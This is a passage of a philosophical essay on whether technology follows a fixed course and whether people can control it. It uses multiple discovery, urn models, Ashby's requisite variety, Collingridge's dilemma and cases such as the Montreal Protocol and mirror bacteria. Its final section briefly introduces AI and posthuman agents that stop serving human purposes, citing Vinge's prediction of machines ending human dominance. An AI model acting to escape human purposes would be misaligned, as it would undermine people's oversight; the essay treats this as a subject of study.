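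Prerequisites also don't guarantee that the next invention will matter when it arrives. The nuclear age that Heilbroner expected has not followed as a stage, since nuclear power supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, less than wind and solar together. He presented his case only as plausible enough to investigate, and knew of no empirical studies. He also accepted that society influences where technology advances. Manufacturers in France and then England tried making machines from interchangeable parts, but the system did not become established in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

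### Tendencies without a purpose

The French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan developed a more cautious view in the 1940s while classifying tools from around the world. Charles Lenay explains it in a chapter of *French Philosophy of Technology*, a collection edited by Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent. Materials, forces and the basic movements of the body allow only a limited number of ways to do a given job, so axes have handles almost everywhere, and arrows balance about a third of the way along. Leroi-Gourhan called these regularities tendencies. On Lenay's reading, they arise without anything aiming at them, just as a lump of soft material dragged through water takes on a tapering shape much like that of a tuna, a whale or a ship.

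Leroi-Gourhan distinguished tendencies from what he called facts, the actual tools of a particular people at a particular time. A people can adopt the spinning wheel only if its other techniques allow it to make and use one, whether it invents the wheel or copies a neighbour's. Roden can accept nearly all of this, but then his claim that technology has "no itinerary" cannot apply to axe handles.

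In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) goes much further. He took 53 prehistoric inventions catalogued by the archaeologist John Troeng and, with a statistician's help, compared the order in which they appeared in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. The orders had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. When he added the Americas, where 22 of the inventions also appeared, the correlation was 0.85. He concluded that the large-scale outlines of technology's course are predetermined.

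The figures are weaker evidence than they look. The list excludes inventions made in only one region. Some of the oldest inventions on it may not have arisen independently, because the people who left Africa took their techniques with them. And prerequisites alone produce high correlations. Suppose that 52 inventions form four separate chains of thirteen, and that each region interleaves the chains at random. The usual rank correlation between two regions will still average about 0.89, though they share only the order within each chain. Kelly has better evidence in the few cases where he can see no prerequisite. For example, he says rock art always came before sewing, though sewing doesn't seem to depend on it.

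### Inventing the same thing twice

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. If Hall had died young, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases of independent discovery. In a 1961 paper, Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Many scientists stop work when they hear that someone else has published first, so their own discoveries never reach the lists.

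However, a list of multiple discoveries cannot include inventions that nobody made. Kelly cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied 1,546 multiple discoveries and found that the numbers of discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare chance events. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are interchangeable. But the same distribution also predicts that some possible inventions will be missed. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, two or more men will reach for the same apple in 264 cases, which correspond to multiple discoveries. Only one man will reach for each of another 368 apples, and nobody will reach for the remaining 368.

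But if the men reach three times, only about 50 apples will remain untouched. The outcome therefore depends on how often inventors try for the same thing. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects estimates of this. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results before publication, two or more teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. It granted patents on about 6.3 million applications over a comparable period, so at most 0.02 per cent involved a simultaneous invention of this kind.

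If the chance that somebody else will publish an idea is 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody will do so for twenty years is 54 per cent (0.97²⁰). Clancy warns that the yearly chance may change as knowledge grows, and that averages hide differences between ideas. He thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can tell will be important. This supports the view that inventions follow a fixed course, because that view is about major inventions such as the telephone rather than the average patent.

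In his later paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Enthusiasts for the thesis tend to omit the condition about attention, which depends partly on what governments and companies will pay for. The newsletter (Roughly) Daily quotes Brian Potter, who writes about technological progress, as saying that the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

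Simultaneous inventors also usually belong to the same scientific world, so their agreement may reflect what they share and doesn't show what researchers elsewhere would have invented. A better test is whether researchers still do the same work when they are separated, and wars have occasionally separated them. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike with each year of fighting. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

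On the other side, Kelly cites six wartime teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States that separately derived the formula for a nuclear chain reaction. They had not been working separately for long, though, since all of them could have read in 1939 about the discovery of fission. Four teams treated the formula as mere theory, and only one of the teams that put it to use went on to make a bomb. Kelly concludes that the general idea of an invention is inevitable but its form is not. He thinks somebody was bound to invent an electric light bulb, but not necessarily Edison's version.

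### The same destination by any route

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a fixed end point for technology, but not a fixed order of inventions. His technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so it would be satisfied whether people came to see in the dark with goggles or with altered eyes.

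Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some technologies might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop, and people might never develop others even though they could. The conjecture also has no deadline, so a capability that nobody has obtained yet is not evidence against it. Nor does it fix the order in which technologies are developed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which would be pointless if the order were fixed. The order could even determine whether the remaining technologies are ever developed, since a civilisation that gets a lethal weapon before the defence against it may not last long enough to develop them.

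Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever people now choose. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor in the end, even if people put barriers in its way.

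Besides simultaneous inventions, their main evidence is the meeting of Cortés and the Aztecs in 1519. The two societies had developed apart for more than ten thousand years, yet both had irrigation, rectangular street grids, professional soldiers and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and his co-founders, who end the essay by inviting readers to apply for a job, also address apparent exceptions. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, and people have refrained from human cloning because it would take decades to bring any advantage. They think nobody can prevent a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They count AI that fully replaces workers among these technologies, so they conclude that the only choice left is whether to hasten it.

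Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that the claim narrows from technology in general to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. He adds that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable if people judge which technologies were decisive only by which ones arrived. That seems right, but its proponents could fix this by naming the decisive technologies in advance, as they have done for AI.

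The stream comparison also leaves more room for human influence than they admit. A dam that holds back the water for sixty years makes a great difference to the people living in the valley during that time. If engineers can hasten full automation, as the job advertisement implies, then neither its date nor what people will have invented or agreed on by then is already fixed.

### Wheels without carts

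Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that different civilisations invented independently. In Mesoamerica, the region that includes central Mexico and the Maya lands, potters made small clay animals that rolled on wheels. But as far as archaeologists can tell, nobody there built a cart before the Spanish came, even though people knew how wheels worked, had loads to move and, in some Maya areas, had straight paved roads.

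The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart, because horses had died out in the Americas some ten thousand years earlier. Drago rejects this, arguing that people could have pushed barrows and that the Incas had llamas. Neither point is very strong, because Europeans used carts for several thousand years before they took up the wheelbarrow, and the llamas were in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the potters.

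But if the usual explanation is correct, it gives little support to the idea of a fixed course, because it makes the cart depend on whether horses happened to survive the end of the last ice age. A determinist can reply that any society with horses and flat ground would have built carts. This may well be true, but it applies only to societies in those conditions, and an itinerary is supposed to hold more widely. Mexico has wheels now because the Spanish brought them, and how Mesoamerican technology might have developed without the Spanish is unknown.

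### One history in ten

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of early, often accidental, events. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner on how this happens. People can at first arrange a new technology in many ways, but they lose that flexibility once they have bought the equipment and formed habits around it. In the 1980s, Brian Arthur, the economist who explained invention as combination, studied the process with mathematical models in which each adopter of a design makes it more attractive to the next. A popular machine, for example, has more repair shops and more people who can teach its use.

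The simplest version works like drawing balls from an urn. Designs A and B are equally good and begin with one adopter each. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each picks A with probability equal to A's current share. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick either design. If the first picks A, A has two of the three adopters, so the second newcomer picks A with probability two thirds.

| First two newcomers pick | Probability | Adopters of A | Adopters of B |
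|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, then B | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2 | 2 |
| B, then A | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2 | 2 |
| B, then B | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1 | 3 |

A therefore ends with one, two or three adopters, and each result has a probability of one third. More generally, if *n* newcomers arrive and *k* of them pick A, any particular order of their choices has a probability of *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the probability that exactly *k* pick A is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. With many newcomers, every final share is equally likely. A ends with more than 90 per cent of adopters in one history in ten, and so does B. If the newcomers had tossed coins instead, nearly every history would have ended close to an even split.

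The winner in a lopsided history is no better than the loser, though someone who saw only that history would naturally look for an advantage that explained the win. The early choices matter most. Once A has eight of the first ten adopters, B ends up with the majority in only about 2 per cent of histories.

Real designs are rarely equally good, and the model gives different results when one is better. Suppose each adopter of A attracts newcomers 10 per cent more strongly than each adopter of B. With enough newcomers, A will take nearly the whole market, but this can be slow: after a million newcomers, B is still ahead in about one run of the model in five. If newcomers favour the leading design more than in proportion to its market share, the worse design can win permanently. So a fixed course is more likely where one option is much better than the rest and people have a long time to find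 out.

The most famous real case is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout helped to stop the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout survived by accident. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy trials in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard, patented by August Dvorak in 1936, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

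Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy trials badly designed and suspected that Dvorak himself had been involved in them. A 1956 government study had found that retraining experienced typists on his keyboard had no advantage over spending the same time on further QWERTY practice. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded there was no good evidence that the market had settled on an inferior design.

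This argument is about efficiency, and the claim that technology has no itinerary does not depend on winning it. If the two layouts are about equally good, only history explains why one of them dominates, as in the urn. French typists still use a different layout, AZERTY. The example is a minor one, though, because offices would have had typewriters whichever layout won. Nuclear reactors are a larger case. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that reactors cooled with ordinary water came to dominate largely because the US Navy chose them early for its submarines. If he is right, a naval decision helped determine the way much of the world makes nuclear power and the kind of waste it has to store.

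### A direction that nobody intends

Accidents have less influence on the course of technology where a mistake is fatal. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains how technology could follow a course without anyone planning it or any law of technology requiring it. He calls the mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Societies differ in their techniques and in how they organise themselves to use them. Those whose arrangements bring more wealth and military power tend to conquer the others, outgrow them, or frighten them into imitation, so these arrangements spread over time whether or not anybody likes them.

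Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 adopt some technique, that all 100 begin with equal output, and that the adopters' output grows 5 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. After ninety years the 10 countries produce nine tenths of the total, even though the other 90 governments still reject the technique. In practice many of them would have given in much sooner. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's leaders had good reason to want railways and a modern army, whatever they thought of the way of life that came with them.

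This is harder for Roden to answer than the lists of inventions, because Dafoe can accept most of what Roden says. He can agree that nobody is in control, that techniques share no essence, and that the whole process has no purpose. Mobility even strengthens the mechanism, because the more easily techniques move, the sooner every rival has the winning one and the more dangerous it is to be the last without it. Competition could also be the system-wide pressure that the argument against an essence could not rule out.

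Dafoe thinks those who stress human choice and those who stress technology's own course can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. A historian studying one factory will find managers and workers arguing over several workable designs, while one comparing continents over five centuries will see firearms and steam power spread almost everywhere.

Competition also explains less about particular techniques than about power. It favours whatever makes a country stronger, and where several designs do this equally well, an early accident can still determine which one is adopted. Competition has little effect on techniques that make nobody stronger, such as ways of tuning a piano, and it can only favour techniques that somebody has already tried. What counts as an advantage also depends partly on rules, as the laws against child labour in factories showed.

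The mechanism also depends on rivals who cannot trust one another. In 1967, Heilbroner similarly thought technological determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which societies had released the forces of technical change but had only rudimentary means of guiding them. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a related objection to the founders of Mechanize. He says humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but the way agency works on a large scale can change. Neither remark shows that rivals will reach an agreement, and in the present race between AI developers they have strong reasons not to wait for one.

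### How much of "no itinerary" is left

An itinerary, as defined here, is a course that technology would follow whatever people chose. Dafoe's mechanism does not quite produce one, because it works through choices. If all the competing governments decided to stop competing, the direction would change. But this makes almost no difference to any single government, because one that opts out alone changes its own future much more than the course of technology.

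Roden's claim is therefore safest for the form of inventions, their timing, and the order in which separate branches of technology develop, where the urn, the war years and the missing carts all support it. It is false if it means that inventions could come in any order. Bostrom's conjecture may be true, but nobody can test from inside a single history whether every history would eventually reach the same capabilities. Roden's claim is weakest for techniques that bring a large and early advantage over rivals. We should expect a strong tendency toward these techniques for as long as the rivalry lasts, which depends partly on whether the rivals can make and keep an agreement.

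## Control: what it would take for someone to direct technology

If rival countries could make and keep an agreement about a technology, they would have some control over it, because they could hold it in a state they had chosen. A driver in a crosswind has control because she wants to stay in her lane, can see when the car drifts, and can steer it back. If the windscreen fogged up or the wheel jammed, she would lose control even if she still wanted to stay in her lane.

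People can try to control technology at three scales. The smallest is a single artefact, such as a lift or a nuclear reactor. The next is a line of development, meaning a technique and whatever people make from it, such as refrigerants or the editing of human embryos. The largest is the whole technical system. Roden's claim is about the whole system, so a well-run lift is not evidence against it. Nor is a successful treaty on refrigerants, unless many such treaties could add up to control of the whole system.

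### How many responses a regulator needs

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby worked out a limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on regulation in machines and living things. He describes a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance sets the row, the regulator responds by picking a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. With some tables the regulator can produce any chosen outcome whichever row comes up, which Ashby calls "complete control". With others it can always produce one outcome but never another, so whether someone is in control depends partly on which outcome they want.

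Suppose rain can raise a river by any whole number of feet from one to nine, and a keeper can set a gate to lower the water by zero, one or two feet. The keeper has three responses to nine possible disturbances.

| Rise in feet | Keeper lowers the water by | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 0, 1 or 2 | 4 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 0, 1 or 2 | 7 |

The keeper cannot hold the river to fewer than three levels. With the gate in any one position, the nine rises lead to nine different levels, so each of the three positions can produce a given level from only one rise. A level can therefore result from at most three of the nine rises. Ashby proved the general result, which he called the law of requisite variety. If no response ever gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by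 the number of responses. The actual minimum can be higher. In Ashby's own table of nine disturbances and three responses, the best choice of responses still leaves five outcomes.

The law partly supports Roden. If techniques multiply and people keep moving them to new uses, the number of disturbances grows, and a government whose responses do not grow as fast has to accept a wider range of results. But the law concerns how many different outcomes there are, not how bad they are. If the town floods only when the water reaches eight feet, the keeper can prevent every flood by lowering the gate fully when the river rises by eight or nine feet, even though the level will still vary between one foot and seven.

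One response can also deal with many disturbances, as a wall keeps out every flood lower than itself. Ashby allowed for this by also dividing the lower limit by *k* when each response can give the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances. With *k* = 3, the limit in the nine-by-three case falls from three outcomes to one. A ban on making a chemical works like the wall, since it covers hairspray, refrigerators and uses nobody has thought of yet.

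Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that Ashby's law is a limited tautology, and that engineers who take it for a general truth about the world may overlook good designs. Ashby himself wrote that the law did not depend on experiment. The important question for technology is how often the law's condition holds. Even when it does, a regulator can do a great deal, as the river example shows.

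### The argument that nobody is in control

The case against control is stronger when it combines Roden's points about growth and mobility with two others, about timing and competition.

1. To control technology, someone has to be able to affect a technique wherever people take it.
2. People can take techniques almost anywhere, and no authority reaches everywhere.
3. While a technique is new and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change.
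4. Those who give up a powerful technique lose to those who keep it.
5. Therefore, nobody controls technology.

The third premise is the dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a line quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), he wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". His example was the car. In 1908, manufacturers could have changed its design quite cheaply, but they could not predict how it would affect the air of large cities. By the time the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to exhaust fumes in the 1950s, people had built the city around driving.

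Roden's argument about posthumans depends on the same difficulty. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people will probably identify the dangerous technologies too late. The reviewer compares this to crossing a bridge and realising it only when looking back from the other side, and says the only alternative would be to stop all technical advance.

### Control without foresight

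Many regulators work without foreseeing anything, so stopping everything is not the only alternative. Ashby's example is a water bath with a thermostat. The thermostat cannot detect somebody approaching with a cold flask. It turns on the heat only after the flask is in the bath and the temperature has begun to fall. Ashby showed that such a regulator can never be perfect, because it reacts only to the errors it is supposed to prevent. It can still prevent large errors by responding to small ones.

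People can control a technology whose effects they can't predict if they can correct errors as they appear. This requires that small errors come first, that people notice them, and that the correction works before the damage becomes intolerable. When any of these conditions fails, unpredictability does imply a lack of control. Suppose the harm from a technique doubles every year, and people notice it when it reaches 1 unit. If they need three years to agree on a response, the harm will have reached 8 units by then. If they need ten years, it will have reached 1,024.

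People also argue about measurements of a technology's effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article that tests Collingridge's dilemma against several decades of experience, describes a related argument about fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody is sure how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, so the fleet catches too many. With many technologies, the benefits likewise go quickly to identifiable people, while the harms come later and fall on everybody.

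Even so, according to the article, Collingridge's dilemma is often less severe than it sounds. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. An engine with a completely new design still burns a known fuel and emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators do not have to wait for a generation of experience with it. They usually act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, but they often catch up.

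Other risks are poorly understood but easier to contain. Nobody can calculate every way a nuclear power station might fail. But there are relatively few stations, and technically competent organisations run them, so engineers can add several layers of protection against failures they have not predicted. The article counts both civil aviation and nuclear power as successes on this basis. It attributes no projected radiation deaths to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and about 4,000 to the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, far fewer than the 13,200 deaths it attributes to American coal-fired power in 2010. The article acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of very rare accidents. Safe waste disposal also remains unsolved in many countries.

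Collingridge also thought control was possible despite his dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies. He wanted people to choose technologies that let them correct mistakes, to keep several options open, and to stop any one system from becoming too entrenched. For instance, a country that gets its electricity from many small plants of different kinds can close a type that turns out to be dangerous, while one that depends on three enormous plants of the same type may have to keep them running. People can follow this advice without predicting what will go wrong, but someone has to pay for options that may never be needed.

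### When the means change the ends

The argument so far assumes that people know what they want from technology, whether or not they can get it. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, questions that assumption. He thinks that in large technical systems people often adjust their ends to fit the means available, which he calls "reverse adaptation". In such systems, he thinks, it is the exception for people to choose an end, find a suitable tool, use it, and judge the result by the end they started with.

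Winner's clearest example is the standardised test, which was supposed to measure education but changed what schools taught. A school wants its pupils to write well, but a machine can score only pencil marks in boxes. Colleges use the test to choose students, so teachers prepare their pupils for it and spend less time on writing. Winner quotes an official of the American testing organisation, who reported teachers saying that schools would not value writing unless the test required it.

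Winner finds the same pattern in large companies and public utilities. A system is vulnerable to the outsiders it depends on, so its managers try to bring them under their influence. Winner draws on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith to describe how firms buy their suppliers, dictate prices to smaller businesses or sign long contracts, all of which weaken the market as a check on them. Firms also lobby the agencies meant to regulate them. Eventually a system's original purpose can get in the way of running it, and the managers find it easier to change the purpose than the system.

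Suppose a thermostat had a loose dial that slowly turned to match the temperature of the room. It would appear to keep the room at the chosen temperature, even with the window open in January. If reverse adaptation is common, people's satisfaction with their technology is equally poor evidence that they control it.

This does not mean that technology is in control instead. Winner accepts that somebody is at the wheel and that the car does not drive itself, but he argues that the driver's relation to the car is not what people imagine when they think of using a tool. Roden can also accept that technology is not in control, since ends may drift in no particular direction.

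What Winner calls reverse adaptation is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. A girl who inherits a piano and comes to love music has also adjusted her ends to the means available, but few people would say she had lost control of her life. The teachers' response to the test seems wrong because they neglected writing while still thinking it mattered. People can notice this sort of drift and try to reverse it. The College Board added an essay to its main admissions test in 2005, though it made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021, after most colleges had stopped asking for it.

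### When governments and scientists have held back

Whether anyone can control a whole line of development is easier to judge from past attempts, the most important of which concerns nuclear weapons. In March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began to sign in 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes.

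Kennedy's forecast makes the result look a little better than it was. He made the forecast while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, with the condition "unless we are successful", and some of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted a bomb. The restraint also applied mainly to countries that didn't yet have one. The existing nuclear powers roughly doubled their combined stock of warheads between 1963 and 1986, to about 70,000, before reducing it.

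The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more complete success. Chemists had developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace poisonous refrigerants, and they seemed harmless for over forty years. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The protocol at first required richer countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew, governments agreed to end almost all production, by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 elsewhere. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have eliminated about 98 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances they used in 1990.

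The protocol has even worked like a thermostat. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although no country admitted to making it. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

CFCs are a good test of Collingridge's dilemma because both halves applied. Nobody knew of the danger while the chemicals were new, and by the time Molina and Rowland discovered it, refrigerators and spray cans worldwide contained them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* classes CFCs among the difficult cases for this reason. But a few companies made most of the supply, and they found substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a fund later helped poorer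 members with the cost of changing over. People managed to replace CFCs, though the change was slow and expensive, as Collingridge said it would be.

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves before any harm occurred. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Researchers broadly respected the pause. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions, and the American government issued formal guidelines in 1976. The restraint slightly delayed genetic engineering and made it more careful, but did not much change its direction. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that we cannot be sure the precautions prevented anything.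 The scientists may have assessed the danger well or gambled and been lucky.

The restraint on editing human embryos has held less firmly. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. His experiment also produced a third child. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly permitted it. By 2025, nobody had confirmed any other births from edited embryos, but several American start-ups had announced plans to develop the technique. Only seven years had passed and the procedure was still unsafe, so it is unclear how much of the restraint came from the rules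 rather than the risk.

### A treaty that failed and a ban that may not have happened

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited countries from developing or possessing biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992. The treaty made the weapons illegitimate, which may have discouraged other governments, but it gave nobody control over what the Soviet Union did.

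Writers often cite Japan as an example of a society giving up a successful weapon. In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly writes that Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543 and that Japanese smiths were soon making their own. The samurai despised a weapon that let an untrained peasant kill a swordsman. According to Kelly, the government centralised gun manufacture and had banished guns by 1668, and the Japanese went back to swords until an American fleet arrived two centuries later (in 1853, though he gives 1879).

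Most of this story comes from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), and historians of Japan doubt it. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that lords kept guns in their armouries and that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to keep wild boar and deer away from their crops. The Tokugawa government did restrict who could make and own guns, and military firearms improved much less than they did in Europe. But Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the arrival of the Americans, so its rulers had little reason to improve them. The episode is better evidence that people can neglect a weapon in peacetime than that they can give it up.

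The newest attempt concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might be unable to control it. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support the work, unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They estimated that making one would take at least a decade.

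If they are right about the danger, thermostat-style correction would not help, because the first error might be irreversible. But their campaign is a counterexample to the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, since they described the harm while the work was still easy to stop. The campaign has not yet faced a laboratory that is both able and determined to proceed.

### What the successes share

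The cases suggest that restraint depends on whether others can cut off the means, whether they can detect a breach, and how much people lose by abstaining.

| Case | Can others cut off the means? | Can others detect a breach? | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Largely, through uranium and plutonium | Usually, through inspections and intelligence | High for some countries, lower for those with a nuclear ally |
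| CFCs | Yes, few factories made them | Yes, by sampling the air | Low once substitutes existed |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Yes, through research grants | Usually, in a small field | A short delay |
| Editing embryos for birth | Partly, through clinics and licences | Not reliably before the birth | Low so far |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Not reliably | High in the eyes of Soviet leaders |
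| Firearms in Japan | Yes, through licensed gunsmiths | Partly | Low until 1853 |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes so far, through research grants | Probably, while few laboratories have the skill | Low so far |

The table weakens the second premise of the argument. An authority can control a technique without reaching everywhere it spreads if the technique depends on something scarce that the authority can reach. A textbook on nuclear physics can travel anywhere, but enriched uranium is hard to make and inspectors can look for it. Tacit knowledge can also be a bottleneck. Control becomes much harder when anyone can copy the whole technique and already has what they need to use it.

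The fourth premise is true of some techniques and false of others. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Several great powers refused to renew the ban in 1907, when aircraft were becoming useful, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya. This is what we would expect from Dafoe's account of military competition. But Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s and has not noticeably declined since. Whether a country loses by abstaining depends on what its neighbours do, and agreements can change what they do. If enough countries abstain, the others have less to fear and so less reason to arm.

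Seven cases are too few to prove much, especially since people remember the famous ones. People have also tried restraint mostly where they had some hope of success, and there are many other techniques that governments might have wished to stop but never tried to. Still, the successes refute the claim that nobody can control any line of development.

### From one technique to the whole system

None of these cases comes close to control of the whole technical system. Almost all of them are prohibitions or delays, which block a technology without choosing what replaces it. When governments banned CFCs, many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

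The successes also concern techniques that people can identify and isolate. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds control harder when a technology is versatile and the danger depends on how people use it, as when drivers cause accidents by using smartphones. Control is also harder when one name, such as "nanotechnology", covers many different activities, because a law may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Both difficulties should be greatest for the technical system as a whole, which is more versatile and varied than any single technology within it.

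Controlling technology one technique at a time would be very slow. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the discovery that made it necessary. If diplomats could conduct five negotiations of that length at once, they would complete about four a decade. They would have to identify the four most dangerous techniques correctly, and new ones would keep appearing during the negotiations.

A rule that applies to many techniques at once is more promising. A tax on carbon dioxide, for example, affects even power stations, cement works and cars that nobody has designed yet. Governments have been trying to limit carbon dioxide emissions since they signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. The world's emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then, although the European Union has cut its total greenhouse gas emissions by over a third since 1990. Governments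 have therefore not yet controlled even this one product of technology worldwide, but the European figures suggest that they can influence it.

Fuller control of the system would require agreement about what state it should be in. The members of the Montreal Protocol could agree that they wanted less chlorine in the upper atmosphere, and scientists could measure it. People have no comparable target for farming, medicine, weapons and entertainment taken together, and many would oppose anyone who tried to set one. Limits are easier to agree on than a target, since people who want different futures may still want to avoid a nuclear war or a plague of mirror-image bacteria.

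## Disconnection: artificial agents that no longer serve human purposes

Roden doubts that people could set even a limit in the case that interests him most, the creation of posthumans, his term for beings that no longer need people or serve their purposes. In 1993, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that machines able to design cleverer machines would end human dominance of the planet. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) makes the weaker claim that descendants of present-day humans could stop being human through technical alteration. He does not say that this will happen soon or that it would be good, whereas transhumanists want to use technology to improve human capacities such as reason.

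Posthumans need not be cleverer than people. Roden imagines a technology that lets brains share rich thoughts without words. Its users might eventually lose language, and with it the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, but gain an ability we have no concept for. It would be hard to say whether they were better or worse off.

### The wide human

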